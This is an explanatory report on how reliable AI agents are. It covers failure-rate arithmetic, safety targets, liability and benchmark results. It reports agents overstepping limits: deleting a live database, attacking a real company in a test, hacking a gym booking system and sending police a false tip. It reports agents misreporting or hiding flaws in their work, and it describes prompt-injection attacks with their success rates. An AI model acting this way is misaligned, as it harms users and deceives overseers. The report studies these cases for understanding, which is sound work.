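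Agents' work can get more review without being worse. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' code in popular projects needed no more follow-up work per line than people's code, perhaps because developers gave the agents small, well-defined tasks. The differences between agents were larger. Compared with the same baseline, the odds that developers would later undo a change were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. A team that reviews both agents equally closely is probably either spending too much time on the best agent's work or missing too many of the worst agent's mistakes.

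## What standard applies when mistakes cannot be undone?

Developers can usually undo a bad change after merging it. The break-even formulas suit mistakes like that, because they assign a single cost to an unnoticed failure and average it over many jobs. That average is less useful to the furniture wholesaler once her agent can pay suppliers, delete records and write to customers without anyone checking first.

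Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measure risk much as the Princeton team's safety score does, by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity. Suppose Agent A makes a $20 mistake in one task in 100, and Agent B makes a $20,000 mistake in one task in 100,000. Both lose 20 cents a task on average. At 50 tasks a day, Agent A costs the wholesaler about $20 every two days, which she hardly notices. Agent B will probably cost her nothing for years and then lose her $20,000 at once. A bank could treat the two agents as equally risky, but a firm with $15,000 in its account couldn't cover Agent B's mistake.

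Pan and colleagues add that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average severity then depends mainly on the catastrophic failures, and a test of a few hundred runs may not include any. So the wholesaler needs a limit on the damage any single failure can do, as well as a minimum success rate.

How reversible a mistake is depends on the action. A bank can often reverse a card payment, but it usually can't recover a wire transfer once the recipient has withdrawn the money. A deletion does little harm if somebody kept a backup. The owner can apologise for a wrong message, but the customer has still read it. Disclosures are the hardest to repair. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged 53 cases in which its agents put user-provided images on outside hosting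 sites during research and evaluation. Taking the images down would not retrieve any copies already made.

Severity is also easier to limit for some actions than for others. If the agent pays with a card that has a $500 limit, no single payment can lose more than $500. An email has no similar cap, since two lines can lose the wholesaler her best customer. For messages and disclosures, she has to rely much more on the agent's success rate, or on reading them first.

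### How often is one in a thousand?

Percentages close to 100 are easier to tell apart as dates, so the table converts them, assuming 50 tasks a day. The last two columns show how many failure-free runs a tester needs to be 95% confident of each rate, and how long those runs take at the same pace.

| Success rate | Average time between failures | Failure-free runs needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
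| 99% | 2 days | 299 | 6 days |
| 99.9% | 20 days | 2,995 | 2 months |
| 99.99% | 200 days | 29,956 | 20 months |
| 99.999% | 5½ years | 299,572 | 16 years |

Only the irreversible tasks need the stricter rates. If five of the fifty daily tasks are payments, a 99.9% success rate on those five would produce an average of one bad payment every 200 days. A card limit could make that tolerable.

A developer has to judge the same rates across all its users. If each of the 10 million people who set up Muse gave it one task a day, a 99.999% success rate would still leave 100 failures every day. A rate that any one user would accept can therefore mean regular disasters for the company and its regulators.

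### What proof costs

If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs on average, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at 2,995 runs. A tester who sees 2,995 successes in a row can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total for the same confidence.

Good agents will also often fail the test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs on average, half the target failure rate, has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. At the wholesaler's prices of $1 to run a job and $10 to check it, each attempt at the full test costs about $33,000.

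That money buys evidence about one kind of task. Three thousand correct supplier payments are no evidence that the agent can safely delete old customer records, and little evidence that it can make payments in a currency it has never handled. Pan and colleagues argue that after any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, the deployer must also retest whatever the change affects. OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months after it launched Dots. A user collecting evidence at 50 tasks a day would need about that long to reach 3,000, and would then have to start again if Dots switched to the new model.

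Testers can save time by running many copies of an agent at once in a simulated company. They can also concentrate on the conditions most likely to cause trouble, such as corrupted memory or failing tools. Pan and colleagues recommend this second approach, which they call accelerated testing. It finds faults sooner, but it doesn't directly give a failure rate for ordinary work, where those conditions occur in different proportions.

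### Targets from aviation and industry

Aircraft engineers decide how rarely a system may fail by working out what would happen if it did. For a large airliner, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for one that considerably increases the crew's workload. IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, has a similar scale. At its lowest level, a protective device such as an emergency shutdown valve must fail less than once in every 10 times the plant needs it, and at its highest, less than once in 10,000.

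Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), whose signatories include Rabanser and Kapoor, recommends that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) match agents' reliability requirements to the setting, as the industrial levels match them to the severity of a failure. An agent that handles customers' money would have to meet a higher standard than an internal research assistant.

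The principle transfers well to digital agents, but the specific failure rates don't. By the calculation above, directly proving a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Aviation avoids the need for such a test partly through redundancy. If three independent systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. For software, the aviation standard DO-178C requires more rigorous development and testing as the consequences of a fault get worse, but it sets no failure rate.

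Neither method works well for agents. Agents that run on the same model tend to fail together, and Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying their failure rates as though the failures were independent. Rigorous software development depends on tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and nobody can do that for a language model.

In open-ended computer work, the severity of a mistake is also hard to predict because it depends on the content and the recipient. An agent may use the same "send" command to deliver a birthday greeting or a message forgiving a $48,000 debt. An aircraft engineer, by contrast, knows what a wing flap is for and can list what happens if it jams.

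The shutdown valve is a more useful comparison. A chemical plant doesn't need a perfect control system if a simple, separate device will stop the process when the pressure gets too high. The $500 card limit does the same job for payments. The bank can test the limit thoroughly because it is simple, and the limit holds whether or not the agent understands what it is doing. Engineers could then reserve the strictest reliability targets for such safeguards. But nobody has invented one for some actions, including sending most messages.

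### When agents went beyond their instructions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, when it should have changed nothing. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that this was wrong and that he recovered the data himself, but a user who believed the agent would have lost the data permanently.

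Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its system for restoring data, and added a mode in which the agent only plans. Like the card limit, the separation works even if the agent is no more reliable than before.

The 2026 cases are more serious. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included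 it.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly, continuing the task when this could do harm. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

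These figures don't predict how often an agent will misbehave on ordinary tasks, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would not give a reliable rate either, since the first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for a closer look. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to study causes and don't calculate rates from them unless they know how much the system was used.

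Anthropic's October report covers less harmful behaviour in more ordinary tasks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company calls most of it persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of an online form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

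The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while doing example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Any list of forbidden actions has this weakness, because its author has to think of every action that should be on it. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the October cases to be minimal. For the tip, that was partly luck, since the police had flagged it as spam. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

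Anthropic has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is also fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but its engineers already knew about those cases.

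OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the model in September, before release. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on the reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead. Both failings matter a great deal when an agent works unattended, and a user who gets a false report may not discover a mistake until it is too late to reverse.

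Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. The router errand needed some persistence after the website rejected the form. It is hard to train an agent to keep trying when a field is empty but stop when a rule forbids it from continuing.

A case from ordinary use shows why the definition of success matters. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, reports that an Australian man asked an agent to get him into a popular Pilates class, and that the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation. The man got what he asked for, so a test that checked only his booking would count the run as a success.

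Experts disagree about how seriously to take these reports. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that AI companies have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, replied that similar behaviour has now appeared in too many places to be a publicity stunt. Schneier's argument is stronger, because one of the reports came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has no product to promote.

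### Prompt injection

Nobody was trying to make the agent misbehave in those incidents, but an attacker can do so through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The model receives the user's request and the planted instructions in the same stream of text, and it may follow the planted ones. In the router errand, the sender of a junk email could have included an instruction for any AI reading it to forward the woman's bank statements, written in white text on a white background so that she wouldn't see it.

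In July 2026, Anthropic published results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which the attacker had 15 attempts (The Decoder and Schneier on Security, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026).

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
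| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The improvement is real, but the figures depend heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results for attacks hidden in material that agents process. These attacks succeeded least often against Luna (2.94%) and most often against Sol (3.77%), the reverse of their order in the table. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

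Repeated attempts help the attacker. In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 38%, so some attacks apparently fail however often the attacker repeats them.

Claude Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 2.3%. Real attackers also look for whatever works and reuse it, rather than picking attacks at random. If thousands of people's agents run on the same model, one good attack may work on most of them.

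Always-on personal agents give attackers more ways to attack. *SafeClawBench*, a benchmark of 436 attacks, tested OpenClaw and two related platforms with five older models. The highest overall attack success rate was 69%, with GPT-5.4, and a version of the platform with extra defences cut this to 22%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near 20% on every platform. Attacks using malicious plugins (add-ons the attacker wrote) succeeded every time with every model.

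Schneier on Security concludes that prompt injection cannot be prevented in the general case, even though developers are getting much better at blocking particular attacks. If so, no success rate on tasks without an attacker can justify giving an agent unlimited power to make payments, delete data and disclose information. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as one would for a junior operator, but restricting its authority as one would for untrusted software.

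### Proposed standards

The most detailed proposal comes from finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent that a bank uses. Michael Hsu formerly headed the US agency that supervises national banks. The document, still a working draft, would make one claim that a tester could prove false: that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls.

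The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are. These are six of them.

| Action | Reversibility |
|---|---|
| Draft an email or report for a person | Full |
| Write a case note or open a ticket | Reversible |
| Notify a customer or publish something | Hard to reverse |
| Wire money | Irreversible |
| File a report with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
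| Change permissions or live systems | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |

Several of the rules prevent a good average from hiding problems. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no Profile, however good its other results are. The overall grade is the weakest of the grades for autonomy, setting, actions and controls. The evidence can be the bank's own description, the bank's own tests or an independent assessor's tests. A Profile expires on a set date, and a significant change to the model or its permissions can cancel it sooner.

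Hsu and colleagues are equally strict about human approval. If the records show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent moves into a more autonomous class, regardless of the bank's policy. To check for this, the bank can occasionally submit a wrong but harmless proposal and see whether anyone objects.

The Profile has a space for minimum requirements but sets no general failure rate for them to meet, so a bank could honestly document a low standard. It also depends on a narrow description of the agent's work. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a platform on which employees build agents for all sorts of jobs would need a Profile "too broad to bind anything". They propose stating only what none of the platform's agents can do. A general-purpose agent could probably be documented only in the same way, which would show a bank how much damage the agent could do but not whether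 its work is any good.

For autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure, the Princeton University researchers give the same range as in their essay, 99.9% to 99.999%, and in March 2026 they wrote that no agent came close. They also want a confidential system for reporting agents' failures, like the one pilots and air traffic controllers use.

Official bodies have so far concentrated on how to test and control agents, and have mostly not set limits on how often an agent may fail. NIST has published a draft method for planning evaluations and interpreting the results. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative prioritizes testing agents' security, identifying agents, and making agents from different companies work together. Hsu and colleagues find no metric or threshold in NIST's broader framework for AI risk. In April 2026, US banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their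 guidance on managing model risk. Singapore's monetary authority has gone further, with a framework that prescribes controls on agents while they run.

The summer's incidents also led to a reporting requirement. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that in October the Trump administration began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models.

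### Who is liable when an agent errs?

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

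The Princeton University researchers cite the case as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents produce. A small-claims decision is weak support for such a broad claim because it doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot in this case only gave advice. But the reasoning extends naturally to agents that act, since a company that is responsible for what its software tells a customer is unlikely to escape responsibility when the software charges the customer's card.

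A California law in force since January 2026 bars one version of Air Canada's argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute being at fault.

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or data that people use for their work. A family could claim for photos destroyed by a defective agent, but a business could not claim for customer records lost the same way.

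A person's own agent could also make a bad deal for its user, such as accepting the $60 credit in the router errand. Almost every US state has adopted a 1999 model law that lets software form a contract even if nobody reviews what it does. The settlement would probably bind the woman, and she would have to seek the missing $24 under her contract with the agent's developer.

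## How well do current agents handle everyday personal tasks?

The best agents finish a little over 60% of everyday errands without a fault on ShellBench, the most recent large test. Its 100 tasks include the dinner with the conflicting files. Koc and colleagues ran it on 12 models between November 7 and 20, 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots.

### How ShellBench works

The tasks come from 10,456,576 requests that people made to personal AI assistants and agreed to share. Software grouped similar requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups. It judged 233 of the groups coherent and wrote a short scenario for each. Independent developers then turned scenarios into tasks, inventing files and applications that the user in each scenario might have. Two people checked each collection of files, and each finished task needed approval from two senior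 reviewers.

The requests are short, with a median of 43 words, but the agent has to find what it needs among a median of 188 files. These include emails, receipts, chat logs, calendar exports and saved web pages. Some of the files are out of date, and some are phishing emails.

A typical task has seven or eight pass-or-fail criteria, and a run has to meet all of them. Some criteria concern correctness and others safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. Ten tasks have automatic tests, and for the other 90, GPT-6.1 Sol opens the agent's files and judges one criterion at a time.

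In each of five harnesses, each model tried every task three times at each of three reasoning settings. One model didn't run in one of the harnesses, so the total was 53,100 runs.

The pass rate doesn't measure how often an agent would get ordinary requests right. Very easy requests may be missing, because an automated review used trial runs from two models to screen the tasks for difficulty and fairness before the senior reviewers saw them. The test also contains few actions that would be hard to undo. In 86 of the 100 tasks, the judge grades files the agent leaves behind. For example, the agent recommends a restaurant but doesn't book the table.

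### One attempt or three

Koc and colleagues report three figures for GPT-6 Astra, averaged over harnesses and reasoning settings. The last column gives the figures for an imaginary agent with the same 62.5% chance of success on every task.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Same chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on one attempt | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Passes at least once in three | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| Passes all three times | 48.8% | 24.4% |

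A user who gives Astra one errand from this set can expect a faultless result about five times in eight. She could raise her chance to the 75.1% by running the errand three times and keeping the best version, but only if she could recognise the best version and the failed attempts did no harm. For a weekly errand, the 48.8% matters more, because it is the chance that Astra gets the errand right three weeks in a row.

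Astra is closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. On average, it passed about half the tasks on every attempt, failed a quarter on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. A regular user could learn which errands to give it. But three good results on an errand are only weak evidence that Astra is reliable at it, because even the erratic agent gets three good results about half the time.

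A 62.5% success rate is high enough to make delegation worthwhile when checking is easy, but far too low for unattended work. By the break-even formula, ignoring the small cost of the run, an errand is worth delegating if checking it reliably takes less than about 60% of the time a person would need to do it.

### Price and harness

| Model | One attempt | All three | Cost per run | Runs failing a safety criterion |
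|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | $1.10 | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | $0.83 | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | $0.19 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | $0.46 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | $0.32 | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | $0.01 | 20.6% |

The top three models are only 1.1 percentage points apart, too close to rank with any confidence, but their prices differ far more. Koc and colleagues estimate that 100 runs with Astra cost about $91 more than 100 with Sol and produce about one extra pass. Paying for more reasoning also improves the strongest models only a little. Astra scored 60.1% at its lowest reasoning setting and 64.3% at its highest, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a weaker model, went from 29.8% to 48.9%.

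The harness made little difference on average. Mean pass rates ranged from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, and the choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.4% for the harness. But those shares depend on including models as weak as Luna. Among the five best models, the harness explained 16.5%. Sol passed between 62.6% and 64.7% of runs in four of the harnesses but only 53.2% in Claude Code, so the wrong harness can lower a good model's pass rate by about ten points.

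Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which came first by 0.01 percentage points. When they rescored the runs without two kinds of criteria, Codex moved from fourth to first. The ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a harness. Cost and speed are better ones, since the average run cost $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw, and the median run took 1.3 minutes in Pi and 2.9 in OpenClaw.

### Safety

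Across all models, 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion. Among runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed on safety. These failures may be the hardest for a user to catch because the work is otherwise correct. In one task, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment, but it fails if it mentions the entry in its reply to the clinic. In a task about freight bills, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

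Safety failures also include some omissions. One task asks for a plan for a day when a child needs picking up from school, and 79.5% of runs failed the criterion about the pickup. An answer that never mentions the pickup fails it. By Koc and colleagues' reading, an answer can fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the tasks they are publishing just by not mentioning the relevant issue. A run that produces no files can fail in the same way. Excluding runs with no files lowers Gemini 4 Carbon's rate from 20.6% to 15.8%.

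The judge may also be too harsh here. Human graders reviewed 17 safety failures it had reported and agreed with only 10. The 9.4% figure therefore probably overstates how often Astra does something harmful, although a parent would consider a forgotten pickup serious.

### Poor work or strict grading?

In the dinner task, the agent gets 180 files, and Zainab asks it for one place to eat that evening. She wants a short note that rules out the places that almost fit and names the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing.

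An agent has to find a restaurant for four people. One can't eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, and another can't eat sesame. Zainab leaves work at 6:20 and has to be back online by 8:45. One restaurant is closed for a private party. A Thai restaurant has a free table, but at its more distant branch, and the nearer branch uses shrimp paste. A third restaurant looks affordable until the agent adds the service charge. That leaves Kesar Kitchen, with a confirmed table for four at 7:15, a note of both allergies and a valid £20 voucher. The files also mention a friend's private family troubles, which the agent must keep out of the note.

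Of the 531 runs, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the note didn't name all five source files, which were the group chat, the calendar, the record of past dinners, the booking confirmation and the voucher list. Grading is pass or fail, so a note that names four of the five gets the same grade as one that sends everybody to the closed restaurant.

In most of the failed runs, Zainab would still have had a good dinner. Leaving out the files she asked for is a small but real fault, because with them she could have checked the note in a minute or two instead of searching through 180 files herself. Without the requirement to include them, the pass rate would be 91% instead of 28.6%.

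The dinner task is an extreme case. Across the whole benchmark, Koc and colleagues found that Astra's pass rate rises from 62.5% to 70.5% without the criteria about naming sources, and to 74.7% if the criteria about out-of-date information are also dropped. Only the first change fairly corrects for strict grading, because an agent that plans a journey from an old train booking has done poor work. On that basis, strict grading accounts for about a fifth of Astra's failures, and Astra would still fail roughly three errands in ten.

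Weaker models gain more from the same allowance. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 rises from 39.7% to 55.6%, so much of its disadvantage comes from leaving out something the user asked for rather than getting the main answer wrong.

The judge's mistakes add uncertainty. On 278 criteria, it agreed with human graders 89.9% of the time. The humans overturned 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. One wrong ruling can change the result of a whole run. If 6% of the judge's passes are wrong and the errors are independent, almost 40% of the runs that pass eight criteria contain a fault the judge missed. This estimate is probably too high, since the errors are likely to cluster on a few vague criteria and the human graders can be wrong too. But when Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The true rate for Astra could be several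 points above or below 62.5%.

### Working through the screen

ShellBench agents work through commands, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would fill in the broadband provider's web form. The usual test of screen-based work is OSWorld, and the best agents have little room left to improve on the original version. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the top agent at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. However, the median task takes a person only about two minutes.

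The replacement, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 everyday and professional tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old-fashioned website. It must find the right amount in a pile of receipts, match it to emails and bank records, and get an employee's details from an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, and a simulated user will answer if the agent asks.

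In June, the best agent completed 20.6% of these tasks. Scores on Steel, a site that tracks benchmark results, show that this figure is already out of date.

| Model | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

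The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run, and OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline. Companies tend to emphasize the partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint reached. The last column is more informative for a user, because an expense claim that is three-quarters right may be rejected. By the strictest measure, agents still fail most long tasks done through the screen.

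Agents are getting faster at everyday personal tasks. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The June agents rarely failed at clicking or typing. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Newer models complete more tasks, but the scores alone don't show which of these failures have become less common.

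### Access to a whole digital life

A personal agent also has to know its user, and two tests from the first half of 2026 tried to measure how well agents do this. Both covered models that are now at least a generation old, so the scores are useful mainly for showing what makes such errands hard.

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a simulated computer for one fictional person, Michael Scott from the sitcom *The Office*. The computer has 17 apps already signed in, 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions. The records agree with one another, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in the calendar, the bank account and the chat history. The 184 tasks, based on requests from OpenClaw users, include sending a colleague $100 and working out what Michael usually tips on food deliveries.

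The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed 55.4% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 29.3%. Opus completed 66% of the tasks that involved a single app but only 36% of those that involved seven or more. The most common faults were stopping too early and never opening an app that the task required. The models rarely invented facts about Michael.

Strict grading also explains some of the failures. All the agents could use a command line as well as the screen, and some worked out an answer on the command line and stopped, although the task required them to use the app. That matters if the task was to send a payment, but a user who only wanted to look up a number may not care how the agent found it.

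*Claw-Anything* (2026) gives the agent even more to read. Each of its 200 tasks comes with more than three months of simulated activity, about 190,000 words in all, and involves an average of ten services. GPT-5.5 passed 34.5% of tasks on one attempt, 53.5% at least once in three attempts, and 20.0% all three times. Of the tasks it passed at least once, it therefore passed little more than a third every time. The equivalent figure for Astra on ShellBench is about two-thirds, but the tests are too different for the gap to measure progress.

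Many tasks were impossible without the activity history, but scores fell as the history grew longer and as tasks involved more services. Agents often found the relevant facts and then failed to act on them correctly. Tasks that needed a phone screen as well as a command line were also harder. GPT-5.5 passed 17.3% of these, compared with 40.2% of the tasks that needed only a command line.

Agents scored lowest on tasks nobody had asked them to do, where they check the user's affairs from time to time and have to notice what needs doing. In one comparison, *Claw-Anything* reports a 6.7% pass rate on these tasks and 25.9% on ordinary requests. An example of such a task would be spotting the $84 router charge before the woman did.

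## How well do current agents do professional work?

The best agent can now do about four in ten freelance projects well enough that a client would accept the result, up from one in forty a year ago. These figures come from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025. Scores on other tests of professional work range from 3% to over 90%, depending on the field and on how much of a job the agent has to get right.

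### Real freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients on the site Upwork. Each consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few very large projects raise the averages.

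An agent gets a project's brief and files and has to produce finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version, and each decides whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of the three accept. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

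In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and some drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next.

By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, set by Claude Fable 5. Some of that gain came from better test conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents now had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The spending limit rose from $30 a project, the figure given in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, to $50 for most models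 and $150 for Fable 5. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% in much the same conditions, so the model mattered too.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports November scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The last two differ by one project out of 240. The 95% interval for Fable 5.2 is roughly 35% to 48%, so its lead is not due to chance. Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks before Fable 5.2, scored 17.9%. Anthropic promotes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects and making 3D worlds, animations and videos with sound. The RLI contains a lot of such work, which may be why the model improved so much more on it than on most other tests.

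### What still fails, and how sure the judges can be

The July report gives examples of near misses. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then hid the flaws with an attractive picture from an image generator. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would have rejected Fable 5's work on all three example projects.

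Fable 5.2 still fails 58.7% of the projects. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, the hardest projects are those with many files that have to be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. However, the article's account of what works and what doesn't closely follows the 2025 findings, so it may not describe Fable 5.2's failures.

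In the July results, agents did as well or slightly better on projects that had taken professionals longer, so time horizons don't describe this kind of work. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

The uncertainty in the 41.3% figure is probably greater than its statistical interval suggests. Judges in the original study spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each piece of work and agreed 94.4% of the time. But nearly all the work was bad, and two judges who each rejected 97% of it at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work got more complex. Now that the best agent passes four projects in ten, judges have to find subtler faults, such as one wrong measurement in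 an otherwise good floor plan, and may need more than eleven minutes to do so.

An AI judge would have graded the projects less accurately than people did. The Center for AI Safety tuned one until it matched the human verdicts on older models, but on newer models it was too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. To spot the fake bathroom picture, for instance, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry, and the AI judge was no better at using such programs than the agents it was grading.

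Even with a perfect judge, an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time wouldn't save money on every project. If a run cost the full $150 that Fable 5 was allowed to spend, then by the break-even formula an agent would have to succeed more than 75% of the time on a $200 project, before counting the cost of checking, but only 24% of the time on a $633 one. Actual runs often cost less than the limit, and Fable 5.2 charges less per token than Fable 5.1 did. Still, an expensive agent is least worth using on the small jobs that make up half of the RLI.

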